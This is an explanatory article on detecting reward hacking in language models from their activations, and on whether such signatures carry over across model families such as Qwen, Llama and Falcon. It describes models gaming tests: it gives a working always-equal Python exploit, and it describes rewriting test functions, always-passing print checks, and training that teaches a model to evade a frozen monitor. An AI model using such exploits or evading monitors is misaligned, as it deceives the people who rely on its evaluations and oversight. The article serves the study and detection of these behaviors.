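# How to test whether internal signatures of AI misbehavior hold across model families

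## Reward hacking and how it is read from a model's activations

Reward hacking is behavior in which an AI system earns a high score from an evaluator while failing the task the evaluator was meant to measure. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring its outputs and making high-scoring ones more likely. Developers now train large language models this way, and flaws in the scoring affect what the models learn to do. In 2026, several research groups reported that they could detect reward hacking from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it writes. Some reported this for models from more than one developer. A signature is a measurable pattern in these numbers that researchers treat as a sign of a particular behavior. Judging whether a signature carries over from one model to another first requires knowing how researchers build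 it.

### Two scores for one answer

The proxy reward, $R$, is the score used in training. The intended reward, $R^*$, is the score the developers would use if they could measure exactly what they want. An output is a hack when $R$ is high and $R^*$ is low.

Labelling a program as a reward hack requires numerical cut-offs for "high" and "low" scores. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to write short programs and gave each program two scores. $R$ was the fraction of tests passed in a suite with known gaps, and $R^*$ was the fraction passed in a complete suite. In their test set, a program counted as a hack if $R$ was at least 0.8 and $R^*$ was below 0.1. It counted as an honest solution if both scores were at least 0.8, and as an ordinary failure if $R$ was below 0.8. They called the remaining programs, with $R$ of at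 least 0.8 and $R^*$ from 0.1 to just under 0.8, "narrow-honest", though raising the 0.1 cut-off would turn some of them into hacks.

For a concrete case, take the task of sorting a list of numbers, with tests that compare the program's output to the correctly sorted list. This Python program passes all of them:

```python
class Anything:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def sort_numbers(numbers):
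    return Anything()
```

Python evaluates `==` by calling the `__eq__` method of the object on the left, and here that method returns `True` whatever is on the right. The test `sort_numbers([3, 1, 2]) == [1, 2, 3]` therefore passes, as would a comparison with any other list, so $R$ is 1. The program sorts nothing, so $R^*$ is 0.

Models do learn this trick. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) studies a public coding environment where a model can use it, end the test process early with a success code, or rewrite the test report. The model's instructions describe and forbid all three. Before reinforcement learning in this environment, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B used one of the tricks in 5 of 1,995 answers. After 360 training steps, the checker flagged 970 answers.

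Reward hacking also occurs outside code. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes models that pad their answers because the scoring favors length, and models that agree with the user because agreement scores well (sycophancy). There is no complete test suite for helpfulness, so $R^*$ is much harder to determine in those cases. This is probably one reason so many experiments use programming tasks.

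A text search can easily find an always-equal object, but some hacks leave no visible trace. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) distinguishes explicit hacking, which shows in the model's written reasoning, from implicit hacking, where the written reasoning looks like a plausible derivation and hides the exploit. A monitor that reads only the text can miss implicit hacking, which researchers hope to detect from the model's activations.

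### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. A layer does not replace the vector. It computes something and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream: at any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything that the layers so far have added to it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the update at layer $l$ is

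$$x^{l} = x^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l} + \text{FFN}^{l}$$

The attention term brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward term (FFN) works on one token at a time. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes at each layer for each token. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model that *hacktrace* (2026) examines for reward hacking, has 36 layers, and its residual stream has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer. A 1,000-token answer therefore produces about 147 million numbers.

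There is no special reason to expect any one of the 4,096 numbers to be meaningful on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole activation space, adjust the model's weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically. So researchers usually look for a direction in the space, which is a weighted combination of all the numbers.

### Building a signature

The simplest method is the difference of means. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used it to find a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, and the same method works for hacked and honest answers.

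Reading reward hacking from activations begins with labeled examples. Ustaomeroglu and Qu labeled whole answers by searching the final code for the three known tricks, without running it, so an exploit that failed would still count as a hack. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) used long transcripts of a model working with coding tools and had a second language model mark the hacking passages roughly sentence by sentence.

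The next step is to run the labeled text through the model and record the residual stream at one chosen layer. An answer has many tokens, so the analyst either takes the vector at a single token, often the last, or averages over tokens. Either way each answer becomes one vector, $h$. The analyst then averages the vectors of the hacked answers, averages those of the honest answers, and subtracts:

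$$w = \mu_{\text{hacked}} - \mu_{\text{honest}}$$

The vector $w$ is the direction. The score of a new answer is its projection onto that direction, $w \cdot h$, which is computed by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. Some analysts also divide by the length of $w$, which changes the units but not the ranking. An answer that scores above a chosen threshold is classified as a hack.

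Subtraction removes what the two groups share and keeps every difference between them, including those unrelated to hacking. Meek and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they computed one direction for passages where the model hacks and another for passages where it declines to hack. The two directions overlapped, with a cosine of 0.35 (0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical). Both kinds of passage tend to come late, just before the model acts, so the researchers suspected that the overlap came from the model finishing its turn. They subtracted one direction from the other to remove it.

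In a simplified example, a model has only two activations per token, $x$ and $y$, and there are four labeled answers. The hacked answers have activations (3, 1) and (5, 3), and the honest ones (0, 0) and (2, 2). Subtracting the honest mean, (1, 1), from the hacked mean, (4, 2), gives the direction (3, 1), so the score is $3x + y$. The hacked answers score 10 and 18, and the honest ones 0 and 8. A threshold of 9, halfway between the two groups' average scores, classifies all four correctly. A fifth answer with activations (4, 4) scores 16, so the monitor flags it.

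A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from activations. One standard kind uses the difference of means, and the other uses logistic regression, which adjusts the weights until the scores predict the labels as well as possible. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) notes that when a straight line can separate the two groups and the analyst puts almost no penalty on large weights, logistic regression tends toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the groups. For the four made-up answers, that direction is (1, −1) and the score is $x - y$.

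| Answer | Label | Activations | Difference of means, threshold 9 | Logistic regression, threshold 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hacked | (3, 1) | 10 | 2 |
| B | hacked | (5, 3) | 18 | 2 |
| C | honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | honest | (2, 2) | 8 | 0 |
| E | unknown | (4, 4) | 16 | 0 |

Both probes classify all four labeled answers correctly but disagree about E, and the labeled points can't show which is right. Both groups are spread out along the diagonal, with the hacked answers further along it on average. If moving along the diagonal is part of how hacking changes this model's activations, the difference of means gives the better direction. Marks and Tegmark argue for using the difference of means in a case with this geometry, where logistic regression tilts away from the feature of interest to avoid interference from another feature. If the hacked answers are further along by accident,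 say because they differ in length, logistic regression gives the better direction because it ignores the diagonal.

Accidents of that kind also occur in real data. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained their monitor on synthetic answers in which the hacks had a median length of 805 words and the honest solutions about 1,080, and they warn that a classifier of whole answers could exploit this difference. The two kinds of probe can also differ much more in direction than in the toy example, where their cosine is 0.45. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) examined whether a model obeys the system's instructions or the user's when the two conflict. Both methods separated the cases cleanly in Llama-3.1-8B, but their directions were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.069 across layers.

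Researchers usually report a probe's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen hacked answer scores above a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and chance scores 0.5. AUROC requires no threshold. If E turns out to be honest, there are six pairs of one hacked and one honest answer. The difference of means ranks five of them correctly but wrongly puts E above A, so its AUROC is 0.83, while logistic regression gets 1. If E turns out to be a hack, the difference of means gets 1 and logistic regression gets 0.83, counting each tie as half a correct pair.

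Some signatures use features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the dictionary as having many more entries than the layer has numbers. Ideally each entry, or feature, matches something a person can recognize. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, compressed such features further, fed them into logistic regression, averaged the resulting probabilities over tokens and layers, and counted an answer as a hack if the average reached 0.5. Using a sparse autoencoder may not improve accuracy much, because *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse-autoencoder features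 did not consistently beat simple linear probes.

### Changing the activations

A probe can show that a pattern accompanies hacking. It can't show that the pattern has any part in producing it. For that, researchers intervene while the model is running. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream, and ablation removes whatever part of the activations lies along it:

$$\text{steering: } h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\|w\|} \qquad \text{ablation: } h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

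Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. Ablating (3, 1) from answer B moves it from (5, 3) to (−0.4, 1.2), where its difference-of-means score is 0. If ablation makes hacking rarer and removing random directions has less effect, the direction probably matters for the behavior. Beigi and colleagues ran this comparison. Meek and colleagues used a gentler variant that changes activations only when their projection exceeds a cap, reducing the projection to the cap.

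The best direction for detecting a behavior can differ from the best direction for steering it. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression and difference-of-means probes on one Llama model. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression detected best and the difference of means steered best. For sycophancy the pattern reversed, which they attribute partly to the data. A successful intervention is good evidence about the direction the researchers intervened on, but not necessarily about other directions that detect the same behavior.

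### One model, one analysis

A model family is a line of models from one developer that share an architecture and much of their training data. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are families, and each contains models of several sizes. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and added models from the Llama and OLMo families. Training a model further produces a new version in the same family. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested their monitor on a later version of the model they built it on, and they list testing on other families as future work.

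If someone follows the recipe on one model and reports an AUROC of 0.95, the direction may track reward hacking itself, in which case a similar direction should appear in other models that hack. It may instead track a quirk of that model that came from its data and training. Or it may be an artifact of the analysis. For example, the hacked examples may have been shorter than the honest ones, or the result may depend on which of two probes was chosen, as it did for answer E.

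A pattern found in one model by one analysis may reflect the behavior, a quirk of that model, or an artifact of the analysis. Repeating the method on a second model family helps rule out a quirk of the first model. It does much less to rule out an artifact, because a length difference in the examples can produce a high AUROC in every family tested on them.

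## What has been claimed about reward-hacking signatures in several models

Studies from 2026 describe reward-hacking signatures in Qwen, Llama, Falcon, Phi and GPT-OSS models. How widely such a result generalizes depends on whether the researchers refitted the detector. In a refitted test, they use the same method to fit a new detector to each model, with labeled examples from that model. In a frozen test, they fix everything, including the threshold, before examining the new model or task. In the studies below, researchers refitted the detector for every activation result that spans model families. They froze detectors only to test one model as it was trained further or given new tasks.

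### The same recipe in several families

In March 2026, Wilhelm and colleagues made the most direct comparison of model families, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. For each model they trained six adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior while its original weights stay fixed. They trained the control adapter on ordinary instruction-following examples and the hack adapter on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that game the scoring rule on mostly harmless tasks. They trained the other four on mixtures with 5, 10, 50 or 90% hacking examples.

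The monitor gives each token $t$ a probability at each of the model's last four layers $\ell$, and then averages:

$$p_{t,\ell} = \sigma\big(w_\ell \cdot \text{PCA}_\ell(\text{Std}_\ell(\text{SAE}_\ell(h_{t}^{\ell}))) + b_\ell\big) \qquad P(\text{hack}) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{\ell \in L} \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T} p_{t,\ell}$$

Standardization (Std) puts the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on a common scale, and principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the combinations of them that vary most. Logistic regression fits $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a probability. $L$ is the set of layers, and $T$ is the set of tokens in the answer, or in the written reasoning if the model reasons first.

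The researchers fitted all of these parts separately in each model, using only its control and hack adapters. They then applied each monitor unchanged to that model's mixed adapters. The results therefore show how well a monitor works on new adapters within one model, but not whether it would work on another model family without refitting.

In all three models, the average score rose with the share of hacking data, though less regularly in Qwen. To compare the scores with behavior, the researchers had GPT-4o judge the final answers and computed F1. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged answers that are hacks) with recall (the share of hacks that the monitor flags) and has a maximum of 1.

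| Hacking data in fine-tuning | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

The control scores of 1 probably mean that neither the monitor nor GPT-4o found any hacks. The rest are fairly high, but Qwen's lowest score is for the full hack adapter, one of the two the researchers used to fit the monitor. This is probably because the labels record which adapter wrote a text, as *hacktrace* points out, and a hack adapter can still give honest answers. Because of these labels, the monitor may also be detecting traces of fine-tuning. A high F1 is also easier to get when hacks are common. If GPT-4o judged 64% of the Qwen hack adapter's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would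 also score 0.784.

The families differed in when the score was high as the models reasoned before answering. In Llama it started high and declined, in Qwen it climbed toward the end, and in Falcon it rose late for the adapters trained on 5% and 10% hacking data and was more even for the others. These patterns held across reasoning lengths of about 64 to 512 tokens. A monitor that read only the last few tokens would tend to get Qwen's score at its highest and Llama's at its lowest. Compared with answering directly, reasoning raised the scores of the 5% and 10% adapters in Llama and Falcon, but had a weaker or even negative effect in Qwen. The study tested only one model per family, so we can't tell whether these are traits of the families or of the three particular models.

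Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, built their detector without any examples of hacked code. They studied Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, which has about 4 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-3B. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on topics other than coding for each of three concepts: taking shortcuts, deceiving, and being aware of an evaluation. In one shortcut pair, the first sentence describes a plan to raise a metric by closing support tickets without fixing anything, and the second describes a plan to fix the underlying problem. For each concept, they used 60 of the pairs to compute the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of sentence, separately in each model. They took the activations at the last token of each sentence, from layers 60 to 75% of the way through the model.

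They then trained both models by reinforcement learning on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a site for programming exercises. The models could overwrite the function that runs the tests, but nothing in the prompt suggested doing so. Both models went through the same three phases across five random seeds. For about the first ten steps, they often rewrote the tests but kept checks that their own code failed. They then mostly tried to solve the problems, with little success. After about step 25, they replaced the checks with print statements that always pass, and hacking became their main strategy. The models seem to have returned to hacking because they earned too little reward from honest solutions. On easier problems, Phi kept solving honestly, while Llama, which solved fewer of them, went back to hacking.

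The shortcut score rose with the hacking rate in both models. It separated hacked answers from the rest with an AUROC of 0.97, compared with 0.51 to 0.57 for directions that track verbosity, formality and code style. The deception score rose a little in both models. The evaluation-awareness score rose moderately in Phi but stayed mostly flat in Llama, although the concept, method and task were the same. Someone who studied only Phi could have reported evaluation awareness as a second signature of hacking. The validation step did not reveal this difference, because all three directions ranked all 20 held-out sentence pairs correctly.

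The direction comes from sentences about support tickets, so its success can't come from accidental differences between two sets of training programs. In that respect it is better evidence for a shared concept than a classifier of adapters. However, every successful hack in this setup contains a rewritten test function, and the score may partly reflect that text. The directions for verbosity, formality and code style rule out only some explanations of this kind.

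Wu and Tang also used the shortcut score during training to lower the reward for answers that scored high on it. The best version of this method cut the final hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9% in Phi and from 78.9% to 15.1% in Llama. The same method reduced hacking in two Qwen3 models, from 79.0% to 18.1% (4 billion parameters) and from 75.2% to 16.0% (8 billion). They do not report how well the score separates hacked from honest answers in Qwen3, so these results are indirect evidence that the shortcut direction tracks hacking in a third family. Penalizing an unrelated direction would be the natural comparison.

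*hacktrace* reports a smaller replication. Its main detectors are for Qwen3-8B, but the researchers refitted them on Llama-3.1-8B for one of their two coding setups, the one where the model may edit the tests. On Llama, detectors trained to recognize attempted shortcuts reached AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.995, depending on the detector. The study's prompts permit shortcuts. Without that permission, Qwen3-8B takes them in about 1% of attempts.

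### Three families compared by questions

Beigi and colleagues trained seven models from three families and compared the families by asking the models questions. The paper calls each question a "direct probe", which readers could mistake for a classifier of activations.

The researchers studied what a model learns before it starts to hack, which they split into three components. Correctness self-assessment is judging whether a program solves the task. Proxy recognition is predicting whether the program will pass the flawed tests. Exploit reasoning is identifying how a program could pass those tests without solving the task. They call the combination PRIME, from the initials of the paper's title. To measure it, they showed the model a task and a finished program and asked one question per component. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the model's answers from 0 to 5.

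The activation experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-14B. At step 200 of reinforcement learning, the researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each question, before the model answered. For each component, they computed the difference between the mean activations for answers that later scored 4 or 5 and for those that scored 0 or 1. They applied the resulting directions unchanged to checkpoints saved earlier in training.

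| Component | AUROC | Onset in activations (step) | Onset in answers (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness self-assessment | 0.86 | 22 | 27 |
| Proxy recognition | 0.90 | 43 | 47 |
| Exploit reasoning | 0.85 | 96 | 103 |

Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two evaluations in a row, began around step 164. All three components therefore appeared well before then, in the same order by both measures. When the researchers held out one type of exploit and tested on it, the AUROCs were only slightly lower, at 0.81 to 0.86.

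These AUROCs measure how well the activations predict whether the model is about to give a high-scoring answer about a program it has been shown, not how well the directions detect a hack while the model is writing one. The ablation experiment comes closer to testing that. Removing all three directions lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without the flawed tests fell only from 0.61 to 0.59. Removing a direction for coding success instead lowered that accuracy to 0.44. But removing the PRIME directions also made partially correct solutions rarer and ordinary failures more common, so the model did not simply go back to solving the tasks. The researchers interpret the result as evidence that the directions play a causal role in hacking, not as a clean way to prevent it.

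The researchers compared families using a single PRIME score, the share of a fixed set of hacked programs for which all three answers scored at least 4. After training, the base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters had similar scores (0.62 for Qwen2.5, 0.60 for OLMo and 0.65 for Llama 3), and all three hacked 45 to 50% of the time. The instruction-tuned versions, which had extra training to follow requests, scored higher, at 0.74 for Qwen2.5, 0.68 for OLMo and 0.82 for Llama 3. The tuned Llama had the highest score but hacked less often than the other two tuned models, at 48%.

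This shows that models from three families answer questions about hacks in similar ways after the same training. It provides little evidence about their activations, because the family comparison does not use the directions from the 14B model or refit them in other models. Two models could explain an exploit equally well and still represent it differently.

The comparison of model sizes also uses the questions. Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters had a PRIME score of 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time. The 7B model scored 0.62 and hacked 48% of the time, and the 14B model scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time. The researchers describe this as a threshold, which would lie between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, but they tested only one model below it. The 7B score is identical to the one they give for the base model, while the 14B figures match their main experiment on an instruction-tuned model.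 Part of the rise from 7B to 14B may therefore come from instruction tuning.

The question scores did predict later behavior within the 14B experiments. Checkpoints that hacked less than 5% of the time but had high PRIME scores were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Checkpoints that already hacked 15 to 30% of the time but had low scores reached only 25%. In another experiment, the researchers switched a hacking model to the complete test suite, and hacking fell from 40% to 3% while the PRIME score stayed near 0.73. When they switched back after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. A model can evidently keep the ability to explain hacks after it has mostly stopped hacking, so a signature of that ability would not show whether the model is hacking.

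### One model before and after further training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu report the highest detection figures for a frozen monitor. They prepared it on the version of GPT-OSS-20B from before reinforcement learning. That version almost never hacked, so they could not collect real hacks from it and instead had Claude Sonnet 5 write 1,035 examples of reasoning followed by an answer. In 534 of these the writer uses an exploit, in 247 it considers one and decides against it, and in 254 it solves the task without mentioning exploits. The researchers then ran the texts through GPT-OSS-20B and recorded its activations at layer 11.

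Their monitor, which is more complex than a linear probe, is a small network that takes the activations of all tokens so far and compresses them into 128 numbers. The researchers trained it to predict how these numbers change from one token to the next, and to make the first number high in passages that adopt or carry out an exploit. They then froze the monitor and applied it to 553 answers from the updated model, which had learned to hack.

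The monitor ranked hacking tokens above other tokens with an AUROC of 0.995, and hacked answers above honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997. A rule that raised an alarm when at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7 caught every hacked answer and raised 14 false alarms. In ten of those 14, a language model judge had found passages related to hacking. The token-level AUROC excludes passages where the model only considers a hack, which are probably among the hardest to classify.

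The freeze was not quite complete. The researchers call the alarm rule exploratory, so the AUROCs, which need no threshold, are safer to rely on. The updated model existed before the monitor, and the people who designed the instructions for the synthetic texts had already read some of its answers. They gave none of those answers to the model that wrote the texts or to the monitor. The synthetic texts and the real answers concern the same three exploits, which the task instructions describe, so the result is about recognizing hacks that the developers anticipated.

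It also covers a single random seed and a single update, which the researchers describe as small. They compared four versions of the monitor, fitted on either synthetic texts or the updated model's own answers, with activations from either the original or the updated model. All four caught every hacked answer with similar numbers of false alarms, so the update apparently changed the relevant activations very little. Similarly, Wu and Tang found that directions from before and after reinforcement learning in Phi and Llama had cosines of at least 0.99. Working after such an update is a much easier test for a monitor than working on another family, where the developer trained the whole network separately.

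Further training can defeat a frozen monitor if it directly trains the model to lower the monitor's score. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained copies of GPT-OSS-20B this way, and by step 720 the original monitor no longer flagged known hacks fed through these models. When they used the monitor only to adjust rewards, it still detected nearly all of the known hacks after 720 steps.

### New tasks and agents

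Other studies each examine a single model. Meek and colleagues took directions from coding transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B and found that these directions also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks, but they did not test another model family. *Steering Away From Shortcuts*, a University of California San Diego thesis, has a narrower scope. It describes a "cheating direction" in one coding model and tests it on 103 tasks from ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass the tests only by violating the written specification.

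Subtracting the cheating direction while the model read the prompt lowered the cheating rate on 103 tasks from 7.8% (about eight cases) to 3.8% (about four), and subtracting it throughout lowered the rate to 1.0% (about one). The share of tasks the model solved legitimately also fell, from 23.3% to 12.6% with the prompt-only intervention and to 13.5% with the full one, so some of the drop in cheating may come from a general loss of ability. On the tasks where the model was most inclined to cheat, it never cheated and solved 31.3% under the prompt-only intervention, while under the full one it cheated on 6.3% and solved 50%.

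Results on new tasks can depend heavily on details of the detector. *hacktrace* reports a frozen test on a second coding environment with two detectors that read the same layers of Qwen3-8B. The detector that used a learned weighting of the tokens reached an AUROC of 0.917, while the one that averaged the eight highest token scores reached 0.634. The researchers had chosen the weaker one as their main detector because it did better in cross-validation on the original data. Performance also varied across new types of shortcut. Detectors fitted without examples of a given type scored 0.99 on shortcuts in the solution code but only 0.76 to 0.82 on tampering with tests.

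In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) took the adapters and monitors from the March study and tested them in agents, which choose actions one at a time and see the result of each. They mainly used ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, to which they added actions that earn reward without progress on the task, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming that the task is complete. Because these actions are explicit, they could count exploits without using another model as a judge.

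| Model | Adapter | Average monitor score | Share of actions that were exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | control | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| Qwen | 5% hacking data | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| Qwen | 10% hacking data | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| Qwen | 50% hacking data | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Qwen | hack | 0.966 | 1.9% |
| Llama | control | 0.005 | 0% |
| Llama | hack | 0.751 | 0% |
| Falcon | control | 0.075 | 4.3% |
| Falcon | 10% hacking data | 0.849 | 0% |
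| Falcon | hack | 0.999 | 0% |

In Qwen, the hack adapter had the highest average score but exploited far less often than the adapter with 50% hacking data. The adapter with 10% hacking data had the lowest score but exploited more often than the hack adapter. Even the control adapter averaged 0.495, just under the March study's threshold of 0.5. In Falcon, the control adapter exploited and the hack adapter did not. Falcon's hack adapter took invalid or otherwise bad actions 86% of the time, so it may have been too disrupted to find the exploits.

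Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high score indicates an internal state that leads to an exploit only in some situations. The table is consistent with that reading, but also with a score that mostly reflects the adapter's training data, although the 10% Qwen adapter is an exception to this second reading.

They also tried to predict the next action from the monitor score. Llama had no exploits to predict. For Qwen, features of the score alone predicted exploits with an AUROC of 0.769, based on 184 exploits in 7,322 steps. The same features predicted bad actions of any kind with an AUROC of only 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as the previous action, raised the AUROC for bad actions to 0.667. For exploits, adding uncertainty improved average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking, but lowered AUROC to 0.744.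 Whether the monitor score is enough by itself therefore depends partly on the metric.

The second environment was WebShop, a simulated online store. A predictor that combined the monitor score with uncertainty predicted bad purchases with AUROCs of 0.596 in Qwen, 0.649 in Llama and 0.907 in Falcon. The Falcon figure is based on only five bad purchases among 781 steps, and the Llama figure on only twelve bad purchases. Steering against the hacking direction reduced exploits in some of Qwen's mixed adapters but did not do so consistently elsewhere.

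### How far each result reaches

The table lists the models whose activations each study used, except where it says otherwise. "B" stands for billion parameters.

| Study | Families and sizes | Tasks | Refitted or frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Falcon3 7B | School of Reward Hacks | Refitted in each family; frozen across adapters of one model |
| Wu and Tang | Phi-4-mini 4B, Llama 3.2 3B; Qwen3 4B and 8B for mitigation only | LeetCode with editable tests | Refitted in each model; frozen from general sentences to code |
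| Beigi and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B; other sizes, OLMo and Llama by questions only | CodeContests programming problems | Frozen across checkpoints of one model |
| Ustaomeroglu and Qu | GPT-OSS 20B | CodeContests | Frozen across one training update, apart from the alarm rule |
| *hacktrace* | Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | CodeContests; a second coding environment | Refitted in Llama; frozen in the second environment |
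| Wilhelm and Kao | Qwen, Llama and Falcon models from the March study | ALFWorld, WebShop | Monitor reused from written answers to agents; predictors of the next action newly fitted |
| Meek and colleagues | Qwen3.5 27B | ImpossibleBench; natural-language tasks | Directions reused across tasks |
| *Steering Away From Shortcuts* | One coding model | ImpossibleBench | No transfer to another model |

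## What it means for two models to share a signature

A vector from one model has no fixed meaning in another, so the claim that Llama and Qwen share a reward-hacking signature can't mean that the same vector appears in both. Researchers have to compare something else, such as how well a detector works in each model or what happens when they remove a direction, and the strength of the claim depends on what they compare.

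### Why the vectors cannot be compared directly

One obstacle is that models can differ in width, which is how many numbers they use to represent each token at each layer. In Pythia, a family of small open models built for research, the 70-million-parameter model has a width of 512 and the 160-million-parameter model has a width of 768. Cosine similarity is only defined for vectors of the same length, so it can't directly compare a vector from one of these models with a vector from the other.

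The problem remains even when two models have the same width. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B both have 4,096 numbers per token, so we can compute a cosine between their directions, but nothing links the first number in one model to the first number in the other. In the earlier toy model with two activations, the difference of means gave the direction (3, 1). Suppose we make a second model by rotating the whole activation space a quarter turn, so that $(x, y)$ becomes $(-y, x)$, and adjusting the weights to match.

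| Answer | Label | Activations, model 1 | Activations, model 2 | Score in model 1 with (3, 1) | Score in model 2 with (−1, 3) | Score in model 2 with (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | hacked | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | hacked | (5, 3) | (−3, 5) | 18 | 18 | −4 |
| C | honest | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | honest | (2, 2) | (−2, 2) | 8 | 8 | −4 |

The two models give identical outputs. The difference of means in model 2 is (−1, 3), which gives every answer the same score as in model 1. But the cosine between model 1's direction, (3, 1), and model 2's is 0, and model 1's direction has an AUROC of 0.5 on model 2's activations, which is chance.

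The same trick works on real language models. If $Q$ is a rotation and a layer reads the activations $h$ through weights $W$, then

$$(WQ^{\top})(Qh) = Wh$$

so the layer receives what it received before. Models also rescale their activations between layers. *QuaRot* (2024) explains that the common rescaling method, RMSNorm, causes no trouble because it divides a vector by its length, which a rotation leaves unchanged. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the numbers, and this does depend on the axes. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to rewrite a LayerNorm model in an equivalent form that one can rotate.

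Training does not push two separately trained models toward the same axes, though they are not exact rotations of each other. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so a cosine near zero between Llama's direction and Qwen's doesn't show whether the two directions do the same job. Cosines are informative between versions of one model, because further training starts from the same axes. Wu and Tang could therefore compare directions from before and after reinforcement learning.

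### Five axes of correspondence

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) discusses what it means for two models to have the same circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task. Neurophysiologists group cells from different animals by features such as function and connections. Trott borrows this approach and proposes five axes along which parts of two models could correspond. The right-hand column below applies them to a reward-hacking signature.

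| Axis | What corresponds | Example for reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job the component does | In both models, a direction separates hacked from honest answers |
| Developmental | When it appears in training | In both, the direction becomes readable shortly before sustained hacking begins |
| Positional | Where it is, in absolute or relative terms | In both, the best layer is about two-thirds of the way through |
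| Relational | How it interacts with other components | In both, it draws on information about the tests and influences the layers that produce the exploit |
| Configurational | Its geometric arrangement | In both, it makes the same angle with the direction for deception |

The configurational example compares angles within each model, and rotation preserves those angles. Nearly all the cross-family evidence in the reward-hacking studies is functional. Wu and Tang's two models, which went through the same phases of training, also provide some developmental evidence.

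Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on a much simpler component, the "1-back" attention head. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and a 1-back head takes it mainly from the token just before. A head's score is the share of its attention that goes to the preceding token, averaged over every token in a text except the first.

Trott computed this score for every head in Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine random seeds per size and 16 training checkpoints. In all four sizes, strong 1-back attention appeared at around 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, and one curve fitted to all the models had an R-squared of 0.95. The differences between sizes were small, with the rise beginning earlier, being steeper and reaching a higher peak in larger models.

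The position of 1-back heads was less consistent across models. Among the 14M models, which differ only in their seed, the heads tended to appear in layer 3 in some and layer 4 in others. Across sizes, there was only some sign that they peaked in the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott used a different measure of 1-back attention, but the developmental results did not.

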